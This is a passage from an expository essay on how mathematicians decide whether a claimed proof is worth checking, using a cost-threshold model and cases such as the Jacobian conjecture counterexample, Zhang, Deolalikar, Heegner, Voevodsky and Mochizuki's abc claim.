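The contributions add up to 4.32 months. Subtracting the three months for the test leaves a gain of about 1.3 months, whereas reading everything would have lost 10.8. The checker abandons 63 per cent of such claims early. Those that pass are much more likely to be right than before, with a chance of 0.30/0.37, or 81 per cent, which is above the threshold of 75 per cent. If the initial chance had been below about 23 per cent, even a pass would not have raised it to the threshold, and the checker should have stopped after the test.

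This result depends heavily on r, the credit for refutation. If r is zero, the same plan loses 2.9 months, and it breaks even only when r is about 4.1. Ordinary refutations usually earn little credit, so many checkers may not find even a three-month test worthwhile.

A test that wrongly rejected some true claims would do the checker little harm, but it would do far more to someone whose correct proof was rejected. If the test rejected one true claim in five, the checker's average gain would drop only from 1.3 months to about 1.0.

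### What the model assumes

B covers only what the checker gains by reading, and leaves out the value of the verdict to everyone else. It is large for a mathematician who could use the new methods and small for one who just wants to cite the theorem, since that person can wait for others to confirm it.

Treating the credit r as fixed also overstates its certainty, because somebody else may find the error first. On the other hand, the model leaves out the value of useful ideas in a framework whose main claim fails. If those ideas were worth nine months, the threshold for a 24-month claim would fall from 0.75 to 0.6.

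In the model, p, t and the quality of the test are independent of one another, but in practice they probably aren't. Mistakes can be harder to find in a long proof in unfamiliar language than in a short one, so a test that works well on ordinary papers may catch far fewer errors in a new framework. Repeating the test may not help much either, because errors that survive one test are likely to be the sort that similar tests miss. After a claim has passed once, the full reading has an expected gain of about 1.5 months. A second three-month test would raise this to 2.5 months if it caught 90 per cent of the remaining false claims, but would lower it to 0.7 if it caught only half.

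Two other assumptions matter for disputed frameworks. The first is that t months of reading always end in a verdict, but mathematicians have spent years on Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller theory and still disagree about it. The second is that the checker knows p, but in practice people often guess it from the author's reputation.

### A counterexample that took minutes to check

A recent result in algebra is at the bottom of the time scale. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X at 02:19 UTC on 20 July 2026 (still 19 July in the United States). Alpöge found it with the company's AI model Claude Fable, after Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem.

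The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of complex numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches or squeezes space near each point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map can always be reversed by another polynomial map if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Alpöge's map acts on three variables. Writing u for 1 + xy, it is

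F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

A checker first computes the determinant, which is −2 everywhere, then substitutes the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) and finds that F sends all three to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, u and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. F has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three different points, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new.

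Many people checked the counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that someone had already verified it in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked it separately in Isabelle, another proof-checking program (2026, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*). Their entry, dated 20 July, also extends the result to every dimension above three. By September, Arno van den Essen, who wrote a standard book on the conjecture, had found a more elementary route to a counterexample (2026, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*).

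Earlier claims about the conjecture had a poor record. Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, both famous mathematicians, were among those whose claimed proofs contained subtle errors, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* (2026). That record hardly mattered to whether the formula was worth checking. Suppose that checking it takes a working day, or about a twentieth of a month, and that refuting it would have no value. With B still at 30 months, the check is worth doing if the formula has more than a 1 in 600 chance of being right.

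Mathematicians confirmed that the formula was correct before they had a good explanation of why it worked. "One can check out that it's correct," Mathew told Roytburg, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Tao pointed out that a map of this degree has to satisfy far more equations than it has adjustable coefficients, so the formula looked like a miracle. The explanation in his 21 July post starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, any of which can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. David Speyer gave a geometric explanation on 23 July, and Gao (2026) later generalised it in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*.

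Work that builds on a result can be harder to check than the result itself. Less than 15 hours after Alpöge's post, someone submitted a largely AI-generated physics paper that drew conclusions from it. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, called the paper completely worthless in his blog post *Various and Sundry* (2026), but said it was not obviously distinguishable from many others in its field.

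### Zhang's paper on gaps between primes

Few important results fit into one formula. On 17 April 2013 the *Annals of Mathematics* received a paper from Yitang Zhang, a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who was little known to number theorists. It proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. Mathematicians had long believed that infinitely many pairs differ by just 2, but they had been unable to prove even that infinitely many differ by less than some fixed number.

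Zhang's methods were much better known than he was. In a paper circulated in 2005, Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım used a number called the level of distribution, which measures how regularly the primes are spread. Mathematicians had proved that it was at least one half, and the paper showed that any higher value would be enough to prove bounded gaps between primes. Work in the 1980s had got past one half for a modified version, but experts tried and failed to fit that version into the 2005 argument. Zhang succeeded by changing the argument to use only numbers without large prime factors, as Quanta Magazine's *Unheralded Mathematician Bridges the Prime Gap* (2013) explains. In his notes *Bounded gaps between primes* (2014), the mathematician Ben Green describes the result as the culmination of ideas from many of the great number theorists of the twentieth century.

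John Friedlander recounts in *Prime Numbers* (2015) how the journal checked Zhang's paper in stages. The editor, Nick Katz, who had earlier found the gap in Wiles's proof, first saw the paper on 22 April and asked several experts for quick opinions. Friedlander replied on 24 April that it looked serious. The other experts also thought it might be right, but each suggested that someone else referee it in detail. Friedlander and his friend Henryk Iwaniec refused too, first separately and then together. They changed their minds on 4 May because the ideas seemed to have a very good chance of succeeding. They checked every line over several long days and reported on 8 May that the proof was correct. Zhang submitted a revised version on 16 May and the journal accepted it on 21 May, according to The Aperiodical's *"Bounded gaps between primes" by Yitang Zhang now available* (2013).

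The quick opinions served the same purpose as the three-month test in the model, but took only days. The full check was also fast, mainly because the referees already knew the framework. Friedlander and Iwaniec had helped produce the 1980s results that Zhang relied on, and they knew where earlier attempts had failed. A mathematician from another field might have needed a year to reach the same verdict. The time t therefore depends on the reader as well as the paper, and an editor can greatly reduce it by finding the right referee.

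Other mathematicians soon had more reason to trust Zhang's proof. In *Zhang's Theorem on Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, Goldston (2013) wrote that several experts had verified it, but he still expected a probationary period of a few months while others looked for errors. That autumn, James Maynard proved a stronger result by a simpler method. On 24 May 2013, in mathbabe's *The Bounded Gaps Between Primes Theorem has been proved* (2013), a former number theorist had already contrasted Zhang's proof with Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture. Mathematicians had understood and confirmed Zhang's proof within weeks, but not Mochizuki's, which was several months older.

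### How much of the cost is the author's choice?

Zhang also made his paper easy to check. He simplified many points and spent two months double-checking the finished paper before he submitted it, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Yitang Zhang's Spectacular Mathematical Journey*. Readers can therefore fairly object that the time needed to learn a framework depends on the author's explanation as well as on the mathematics. If the author explains a theory badly, each reader has to do work that the author could have done once.

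The geometer William Thurston accidentally drove other mathematicians out of the study of foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. As he recalls in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he proved a rapid series of theorems about them, and mathematicians began advising one another to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out". He concluded that people want personal understanding more than knowledge. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into lectures and notes that passed on his way of thinking.

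Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn wanted mathematicians to separate speculation more clearly from proof. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), they warned that Thurston was extraordinarily able and should be careful about assuming that others could learn as he did, through informal channels. A lecture can give the audience a good feel for a theory, but someone checking a suspected mistake needs the details in writing.

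Chris Olah and Shan Carter named the problem in *Research Debt* (2017), an essay in the online journal *Distill*. Research debt is the explanatory work that a field has left undone. An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to understand it, so the total effort is roughly a + bN, where a is the author's effort to explain the idea, b is each reader's effort to understand it, and N is the number of readers. In the threshold model, suppose an author spends six months on an exposition that cuts the reading time from 24 months to 12. Ten readers would save 120 months in total. Each would also need only a 25 per cent chance that the claim is right, instead of 75 per cent, to decide to read it.

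Olah and Carter doubt that many good researchers are obscure on purpose. They think researchers usually gain too little from pausing new work to explain old results, because colleagues don't treat explanation as a real contribution. A researcher making a contested claim has less of an excuse, because they will get little credit for the claim if nobody can follow it.

Authors can't always make their work easier to understand by trying harder. Olah and Carter say that a good explanation can take as much effort and insight as the original discovery, and Fukaya's efforts to explain his work in symplectic geometry failed. Readers also have trouble telling whether the explanation is careless or the subject is difficult until they have done some of the reading.

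An author who can't make the whole framework easy to learn may still be able to offer a quick first test, such as a special case worked out in full or a consequence that others can check by calculation. In the earlier example, where the claim had a 30 per cent chance of being right and would take two years to read, such a test was enough to make starting worthwhile.

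## Deciding whether to read: reputation, plausibility and their errors

To apply the threshold model, a checker needs to estimate p, the chance that a claim is right, before reading it. People guess p from screening signals, which are clues that are easy to check, such as the author's record, the paper's methods and how it is written. For many claims, this guess is the only assessment anyone makes.

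### What readers look for

In January 2008, Scott Aaronson, who studies the limits of computation, wrote a blog post called *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*. He asked how a reader can decide in ten minutes or less whether a complicated solution to a famous problem is worth reading. People had been asking him about a preprint that claimed a fast method for telling whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. He hadn't read it, and replied that if he read all such papers he would have no time for anything else. The preprint's author soon withdrew the claim because of a mistake.

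Aaronson's ten signs fall into a few groups:

| What the reader looks at | Signs that the claim is wrong |
|---|---|
| Grasp of the problem | The authors misunderstand the question. |
| Known obstacles | The result contradicts a known impossibility theorem, or the argument would also prove something stronger and perhaps false, and the authors never mention it. |
| Techniques | The paper goes straight into technicalities without a new idea, or its methods seem too weak for the problem. |
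| Earlier work | The paper doesn't build on any. |
| Writing | The authors don't use TeX, the standard software for typesetting mathematics. They spend pages on textbook material, dwell on practical or philosophical consequences, or retreat from "we show" to "seems to work" by the end. |

He considered weak methods the hardest sign to apply, but often the decisive one. Greiffenhagen's referees watched for the same thing.

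The obstacle signs are easiest to see with the P versus NP problem, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. One such problem, 3SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Nobody knows a fast method for it, and if P is not NP there isn't one. There are fast methods for 2SAT, the version with two variables in each condition. So an argument that 3SAT is hard must be wrong if it would work equally well for 2SAT. In August 2010 Aaronson, in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, wrote that he was fairly sure this test had refuted every attempted proof he had seen. The test also takes very little effort, because a reader can ask the author why the proof fails for 2SAT.

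Aaronson's 2010 list added partial results. He considers P versus NP dozens of steps beyond anything people can prove today, so he would expect a real proof to settle some easier open questions along the way and to include the known theorems as special cases. He also wanted an overview explaining how the author got past the barriers that stopped everyone else, and a division into lemmas and theorems, which makes mistakes quicker to find.

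These are all one expert's rules of thumb. Aaronson wrote that the TeX test alone catches at least 60 per cent of wrong breakthroughs, but he gave no data. People can also disagree about whether a paper shows a given sign. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a fast method for deciding whether a number is prime, and their short paper was correct. A reader of Aaronson's 2008 post objected that it would have failed three of the tests because it had no new idea, ignored earlier work and used weak methods. Aaronson replied that he had immediately seen a big new idea in it and a reason why nobody had tried it before. He could see this because he knew the field, but a quick checklist is supposed to make such knowledge less necessary.

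Since 2008, a paper's form has also become much less useful for deciding whether to read it. Learning TeX used to take some effort, so using it was some evidence that a person had contact with working mathematicians. Now anyone can have a language model typeset an argument and give it the tone of a journal article.

### A base-rate example

Suppose that 1,000 people claim to have solved famous problems and ten of them are right. A reader screens the claims with a signal that correctly classifies 90 per cent of the right ones and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. Nine right claims pass, along with 99 of the 990 wrong ones. A claim that passes still has only about an 8 per cent chance of being right, and the reader has rejected one of the ten correct solutions.

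To recover it, somebody would have to read the 892 rejected papers. At ten hours each, about what Greiffenhagen's editors expect of a normal referee, that would take roughly five years of full-time work, and few people would call the reader unreasonable for not doing it.

The reader will probably want more signals, since in the earlier illustration even a proof that takes 12 months to check was worth reading only above a 25 per cent chance. If every signal is equally accurate and errs independently of the others, the numbers change like this:

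| Signals a claim must pass | Right claims left | Wrong claims left | Chance that a remaining claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 1.0 | 88% |

Two signals are enough to justify reading a proof that takes 12 months to read. A 24-month proof needs a 75 per cent chance of being correct, which requires all three signals, and a reader who requires all three discards more than a quarter of the correct solutions.

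In practice, the signals' errors are correlated. A person who has worked alone for twenty years is likely to have no track record, use old-fashioned terms and cite the wrong papers, all because of that isolation. Adding signals therefore removes fewer wrong claims than the table suggests, and the correct claims that readers skip tend to come from the same sort of author.

### Deolalikar's week

Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, privately circulated a 102-page manuscript in which he claimed to prove that P does not equal NP. A blog revealed it on 7 August 2010. The next day the complexity theorist Richard Lipton (2010), in *A Proof That P Is Not Equal To NP?*, called it a serious attempt, though he had only glanced at it. He mentioned Deolalikar's position, his research on networks and his earlier work on a version of the problem for infinite computations, so the paper got a hearing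 mainly because of its author's record.

Deolalikar's manuscript on P≠NP had very good readers. Lipton (2010), in *Update on Deolalikar’s Proof that P≠NP*, named Timothy Gowers, Gil Kalai, Ken Regan, Terence Tao and Suresh Venkatasubramanian among those trying to understand the argument by 10 August. Tao helped by splitting up the question of whether the proof was correct. He asked separately whether it would work after minor changes and whether it would after major ones, as Lipton (2010) reported the next day in *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof*. This let people reach a verdict on the manuscript without first settling whether anything could be saved from it.

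Two objections were the most damaging. Deolalikar argued from the way the solutions of a hard problem are arranged, but Ryan Williams pointed out that much easier problems can have solutions arranged in a similar way. This objection is close to the 2SAT test. The other concerned finite model theory, which Deolalikar used to describe the problems in P with logical formulas. Neil Immerman, a leading expert on the subject, wrote to him about two flaws in that part of the paper, and Lipton published the letter on 12 August in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar’s Proof?* (2010). Lipton and Regan summarised the main problems on 15 August in *The P≠NP “Proof” Is One Week Old* (2010), by which time the previous discussion had passed 250 comments.

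Aaronson had bet $200,000 of his own money against the proof before the matter was settled. He had guessed that the mistake would be in the use of logic, and said he was almost embarrassed by how little understanding had gone into the guess. He thought many complexity theorists, perhaps most, had reached the same conclusion just as fast but were too cautious to say so publicly. His eight signs are less impressive as a prediction than the bet, because he published them after others had found the flaws.

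Checking Deolalikar's paper took a lot of expert time. Lipton wrote in Communications of the ACM that he lost his Sunday to it and then the rest of the week. Aaronson thanked the people who had done the reading, but warned that such an effort would not be possible if claims of this quality started to arrive several times a year. Others doubted that the community owed the paper this effort at all. A contributor to a logicians' mailing list, in the thread *P NP buzz*, compared the paper to rough notes and said it was not the job of computer scientists to work out what Deolalikar might have meant. Lance Fortnow (2010) wrote on his blog that Deolalikar was following the usual script for failed proofs and had reached stage five of twelve. This annoyed some readers, who had enjoyed the discussion and thought they had learned from it.

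Deolalikar did not concede. In mid-September a reader of Lipton's *An Update on Vinay Deolalikar's Proof* (2010) reported that, according to Immerman, Deolalikar had sent out a revised version. No version has won acceptance.

### Heegner and the class number one problem

Kurt Heegner's 1952 paper looked unpromising in almost every respect, but it was essentially right. It solved a problem that goes back to Gauss. Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way. When the square root of a negative number is added to the system, factorisation usually stops being unique, and the class number measures how badly uniqueness fails. A class number of 1 means that factorisation is still unique. Mathematicians knew of nine such systems, and in 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved that there was at most one more. Heegner proved that there is no tenth.

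Kurt Heegner published *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* in 1952, when he was 58 and poor and had recently been seriously ill. He was a private scholar who worked on electronic engineering as well as mathematics and never held a university appointment, according to Samuel Patterson in *The life of Kurt Heegner*. Zentralblatt, a journal that reviews mathematical papers, has published two reviews of Heegner's paper. Bruno Schoeneberg wrote in the first, in 1954, that he could not understand the proofs in several places. Patterson, who wrote the second in 2011, thinks the original reviewers made no great effort to follow the argument.

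Heegner relied on a nineteenth-century theory of special functions set out in Heinrich Weber's *Algebra*. In *Heegner Points*, Bryan Birch (2004) judges that this theory had gone so far out of fashion that in 1952 nobody left knew it well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done. He also calls the paper's style amateurish and rather mystical. Although the theory was old, readers would still have had to learn it before they could follow the paper.

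Heegner's paper received no verdict, but people commonly said that its proof depended on an unproved conjecture of Weber's. This was false, because Heegner used the conjecture elsewhere in the paper but not in solving the class number problem. Harold Stark (2007), in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, recalls coming across the paper in 1963, while working on his doctorate. Participants at a conference in Boulder that year reaffirmed the view that Heegner was wrong, which Stark calls fortunate for himself, if not for mathematics, because it left him free to graduate on related work.

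Heegner died early in 1965, and his claim got readers only after the result no longer depended on it. In 1966 Stark and Alan Baker each proved that there is no tenth system, and Stark's paper drew attention back to Heegner's. Birch had also been told that Heegner was wrong. He had to read Weber first, and he says his German wasn't good, but by the end of 1967 he had decided that Heegner was right. Max Deuring, Carl Ludwig Siegel and others soon published their own accounts.

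In a review, Patterson partly defends the sceptics. The literature on Weber's theory contained mistakes, and Heegner was the first to rely on the theory's full strength to solve an open problem, so people had reason to wonder whether it would hold. But Patterson suspects that the leading German mathematicians would have tried harder if Heegner had been an established figure instead of an eccentric outsider.

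Ignoring Heegner's paper delayed the development of a valuable method as well as the credit for one theorem. Heegner had also proved new results about which whole numbers can be the area of a right-angled triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. Birch says that this part was clearly correct, but nobody noticed that it contained the beginnings of the method, which Birch and others developed into what are now called Heegner points. In 1982, thirty years after the paper, Benedict Gross and Don Zagier used these points to prove a major theorem about elliptic curves. The loss from wrongly rejecting a claim can therefore be much larger than B in the threshold model.

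Yitang Zhang was almost as obscure as Heegner when he submitted his paper on gaps between primes, but experts already knew the methods he used and read the paper within weeks. This suggests that familiar methods can make up for an author's lack of reputation, though two cases are weak evidence.

### De Branges's mixed record

Reputation is harder to use when an author has been both badly wrong and spectacularly right. Louis de Branges of Purdue University had already announced results that failed when, in 1984, he claimed to have proved the Bieberbach conjecture. Ludwig Bieberbach had proposed it in 1916. Suppose that a function

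f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

never takes the same value twice inside the circle of radius 1. The conjecture says that the size of each coefficient aₙ is at most n. By 1984 mathematicians had proved this only up to n = 6.

De Branges's argument was part of a book-length manuscript, and American colleagues were slow to read it. That spring he visited Leningrad, where a seminar of specialists went through the proof with him and confirmed it. One of them was Isaak Milin, whose own stronger conjecture de Branges had actually proved. The seminar had the right expertise and the author in the room, which made t much smaller than for someone reading the manuscript alone. A much shorter version appeared in *Acta Mathematica* in 1985.

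This success did not win him readers for long. De Branges later announced proofs, most publicly in 2004, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed. Hardly any mathematicians are known to have worked through them. Experts had some reason beyond his reputation to decline, since in 2000 Brian Conrey and Xian-Jin Li had published counterexamples to conditions that his approach needed. A counterexample to one version of an argument lowers p for the next version, though it doesn't refute it. De Branges's methods also take a long time to learn. Mathematicians could reasonably have given him another hearing because of his success in 1984, or declined because of everything else they knew about his work.

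### An email from a stranger

In the summer of 2026, Kevin Buzzard was at a music festival when he noticed an email from somebody he had never heard of. The subject line announced a complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. He assumed the sender was a crank. A week later, while working through nearly 1,000 unread messages, he discovered that the email came from Anthropic and that the claim was true. He describes this in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena.

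Buzzard knew more than almost anyone about how hard this was. He had £1 million and five years to formalize part of the proof himself, and had promised only to reduce the theorem to what mathematicians knew by the 1980s. Judging from that experience, it was very unlikely that a stranger had formalized the whole proof. But AI systems had become much better at formalization, so his experience was out of date. People learn base rates from past claims, so their guesses are least reliable just after a change in what authors can do.

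The mistake did little harm because Buzzard could compile the code and run a checking program on it, without trusting the sender or reading millions of lines. A wrong first guess matters less when a second look is certain and easy. Heegner's proof, by contrast, got a second look only after two other people had solved his problem.

### Trust without checking

Signals such as reputation can also make people too trusting. Vladimir Voevodsky won a Fields Medal in 2002, and spent much of his later career on checking proofs by computer because of mistakes in his own work. In *Univalent Foundations*, a talk in Princeton, Voevodsky (2014) describes one mistake that remained in public view for years.

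Around 1990 Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a proof of Alexander Grothendieck's idea that an algebraic object called an ∞-groupoid can describe any shape up to continuous deformation. The ∞-groupoid records the points of the shape, the paths between them, the deformations of one path into another, and so on without end. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that it was enough to use a strict version, in which the rules for combining these hold exactly rather than only up to a further deformation.

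In October 1998 Carlos Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, showed that the strict version cannot describe even an ordinary sphere. His argument starts from an old observation. Take two deformations a and b, each of which begins and ends with the path that stays at one point, and let e be the deformation that does nothing. There are two ways of combining deformations, written ∘₀ and ∘₁ here. In the strict version e has exactly no effect under either, and one can exchange the order of the two operations, so

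a ∘₁ b = (a ∘₀ e) ∘₁ (e ∘₀ b) = (a ∘₁ e) ∘₀ (e ∘₁ b) = a ∘₀ b

Putting e on the other side of each gives a ∘₁ b = b ∘₀ a in the same way. The two operations are therefore identical, and the order of a and b doesn't matter. On a real sphere, a ∘ b and b ∘ a are equal only up to a further deformation, which carries information about the sphere that the strict version cannot represent.

Aaronson's question about known obstacles would not have exposed the mistake. Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins had already published a similar limitation, but for a narrower definition in which every step has an exact inverse. Kapranov and Voevodsky knew about it and noted the difference. They had also discussed a criticism like Simpson's and convinced each other it did not apply. Voevodsky was sure they were right until the autumn of 2013.

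Voevodsky blames two things for the delay. First, Simpson had a counterexample but could not say which step of the original proof was wrong, so readers could not tell whose paper contained the mistake. Second, both Kapranov and Voevodsky had strong reputations by 1998. Other researchers became doubtful and stopped using the result, but nobody publicly challenged them.

Later papers show that the question was settled slowly. *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* (2005) reported that Simpson had concluded that one of the two papers must contain an error. Simon Henry wrote in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) that mathematicians largely accepted Simpson's side, but that as far as he knew it was still unclear where the mistake was. He suspected the proof of Lemma 3.4, which seemed to rely on joining certain diagrams that cannot always be joined. In *Diagrammatic sets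 and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020), Amar Hadzihasanovic traced the fault to a single sentence in that proof and gave a counterexample to it. *Semi-strictification of $(\infty, n)$-categories* (2025) took only a few lines to describe the matter as settled.

Voevodsky kept believing a false theorem for 15 years after it was correctly refuted, about as long as experts took to recognise that Heegner's proof was correct. The delay did less damage in Voevodsky's case, because cautious researchers had stopped relying on the theorem. But a newcomer to the subject in 2005 would have found two incompatible papers and no public statement of which was right.

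His other mistake was in a paper that people did use. Voevodsky wrote it in 1992–93, and from 1993 several groups studied it in seminars and built on it without noticing that a key lemma was false. He found out only in 1999–2000, when Pierre Deligne took notes at his lectures and checked every step. A weaker lemma turned out to be enough, and the corrected argument appeared in 2006. Voevodsky concluded that when a trusted author writes a technical argument that resembles ones known to be correct, people hardly ever check it in detail. This is partly reasonable, since most such arguments are right. But a mistake does more harm when more people build on the paper, so readers should have been more careful with this one as it became popular. Its popularity seems to have reassured them instead.

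### Are the signals fair?

Part of what happened to Heegner is what Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), where a hearer gives someone less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about who they are. Colin Rittberg, Fenner Tanswell and Jean Paul Van Bendegem applied the idea to mathematics in *Epistemic injustice in mathematics* (2020). One of their examples is a kind of folk theorem, a result that the specialists all know but nobody has written up properly. Outsiders cannot look it up, and may appear ignorant for not knowing it. Rittberg and his colleagues also point out that some obstacles to taking part in mathematics are not injustices, presumably including the need to learn enough to write a valid proof.

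The base-rate example shows how a signal can be accurate on average but unfair to one group. Suppose that eight of the ten correct solutions come from established researchers and two from outsiders. If 95 per cent of the established researchers' correct solutions pass the signal and 70 per cent of the outsiders' do, then 7.6 + 1.4 = 9 of the ten pass on average. The signal still passes 90 per cent of correct solutions overall, but an outsider with a correct proof is six times as likely to go unread as an established researcher with one.

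Screening by the text instead of the author reduces the disadvantage to outsiders but does not remove it. Outsiders are less likely to know which barriers to discuss. They are also less likely to have an expert to thank in the acknowledgements, something one commenter on Aaronson's 2008 post looked for. Even the choice of subject can count against a person. Aaronson listed reliance on descriptive complexity, the branch of logic that Deolalikar used, as a warning sign. The computer scientist Albert Atserias objected that this was unfair to the field. Aaronson agreed and compared it to profiling passengers at an airport, but he still thought it would be a mistake to ignore the sign when other warning signs were also present.

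The usual reply is that no community can read everything, so some work will always go unread. Aaronson described his own choice as either being remembered as the reactionary who failed to recognise a new Ramanujan or spending his life proofreading cranks. The reply is strong, because reading every claim for the sake of fairness would use up the time of the few people able to check any, and most of those who benefited would be people whose proofs were wrong. An author also has no right to any particular person's attention.

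But lack of time doesn't justify using every signal, and some signals are harder on outsiders than others. An author can answer a question about 2SAT, or learn TeX, as one self-described outsider advised others to do in the comments on Aaronson's post, but can't get a university post just to have a paper read. When two signals are about equally informative, a community has good reason to prefer the one that authors can do something about. Lack of time is also a poor excuse for relying on a famous author's unchecked lemma, because people who build on a lemma have already decided to spend years on its consequences.

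Readers who decline to check a paper can at least avoid saying that it is wrong. Experts had no duty to learn Weber's theory to check Heegner's proof. But instead of repeating that the proof was incorrect, people at the 1963 conference could just as easily have said that nobody there had worked through it.

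## Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture

Unlike Heegner, an outsider whose methods had gone out of fashion, Shinichi Mochizuki was an established mathematician when he announced a proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012. He had taken his doctorate at Princeton in 1992 under Gerd Faltings, a Fields medallist, and had a reputation for careful and powerful work at the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) in Kyoto. Leading number theorists wanted to read the proof. Some have spent years on it since, and it is still contested.

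### The conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns two positive whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and their sum c. Let d stand for the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. In 1 + 8 = 9, 8 is 2 × 2 × 2 and 9 is 3 × 3, so d is 2 × 3, or 6. Here c is larger than d, which is unusual. In 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so d is 210, ten times as large as c.

David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed in the mid-1980s that c is rarely much larger than d. Cathy O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, a post on her blog mathbabe, gives the exact statement. For every ε greater than 0, only finitely many such triples satisfy

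c > d^(1+ε)

Since 9 is about 6^1.23, the triple 1 + 8 = 9 is an exception when ε is 0.2 but not when it is 0.3. The conjecture would be false without ε, because the sums 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ would give infinitely many exceptions. The number 9ⁿ − 1 is divisible by 8, and a factor of 8 contributes only a single 2 to d, so d is at most 3 × (9ⁿ − 1)/4, which is less than c for every n.

The conjecture has many consequences. For example, suppose that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where n is at least 4 and x, y and z have no common factor. The primes that divide xⁿ, yⁿ and zⁿ are the ones that divide x, y and z, so their product d is at most xyz, which is less than z³. Then d^(4/3) is less than z⁴, which is at most zⁿ, or c. Every such solution would be an exception to the abc conjecture with ε = 1/3, so there could be only finitely many. Wiles had already proved there are none by another method, but the conjecture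 would also settle many open questions. A number theorist who learned a method that proved it would have gained a great deal.

### From numbers to symmetries

Mochizuki tries to prove the abc conjecture by proving an inequality that Lucien Szpiro proposed for elliptic curves, which are defined by certain cubic equations. Each curve has a discriminant and a conductor. Both numbers are built from the primes at which the curve degenerates, but each prime appears roughly once in the conductor and can be repeated in the discriminant. Szpiro's conjecture limits how large the discriminant can be relative to the conductor. For a suitable curve built from a, b and c, this becomes a limit on c relative to d.

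*Notes on the Oxford IUT workshop by Brian Conrad* (2015) explains the strategy of inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) to mathematicians outside the subject. Mochizuki is an expert in anabelian geometry, which studies how much of a geometric object one can rebuild from its symmetries alone. He encodes a curve's discriminant in such symmetries, then works only with the symmetries and some related data instead of the curve. This gives him more freedom, because he can rearrange the symmetries in ways that don't correspond to any rearrangement of the numbers they came from.

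Conrad, a specialist at Stanford, thought this was a respectable kind of plan. Wiles did something similar when he extracted symmetry data from an elliptic curve and worked with the data instead of the curve. But Conrad could not see how the extra freedom leads to an inequality about discriminants.

### The step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12

The inequality is supposed to appear in the third of Mochizuki's four papers, where he deduces Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11. A drastically simplified version, with invented letters and numbers, shows why this step matters. Let h be the quantity he needs to bound, roughly the logarithm of the discriminant. Sizes here are logarithms, so they can be negative.

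Theorem 3.11 describes an algorithm that rebuilds a certain object in a different copy of ordinary arithmetic. The rebuilding is imprecise, so there is a range of possible outputs. None is larger than −Nh + E, where N is a large number that comes from the construction and E allows for the imprecision. A second object has size −h. If this second object is one of the possible outputs, then

−h ≤ −Nh + E, and so h ≤ E/(N − 1)

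If N is 10 and E is 90, the inequality −h ≤ −Nh + E means h can't be more than 10, which is the kind of limit Szpiro's conjecture needs. But Mochizuki computes the sizes on the two sides in different settings, and comparing them makes sense only on a common scale. If converting to that scale multiplies the left side by N, the inequality becomes −Nh ≤ −Nh + E, which is true for every h and so places no limit on it.

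The dispute is about whether Mochizuki has shown that he can compare the two sizes without such a conversion. He says keeping the copies of arithmetic separate is essential. James Douglas Boyd, a writer who interviewed him at length, is doubtful. In a comment on Woit's post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025), Boyd compared the arrangement to typing half of a formula with a syntax error into one computer and half into another so that neither reports the error.

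### Three years of discouraged readers

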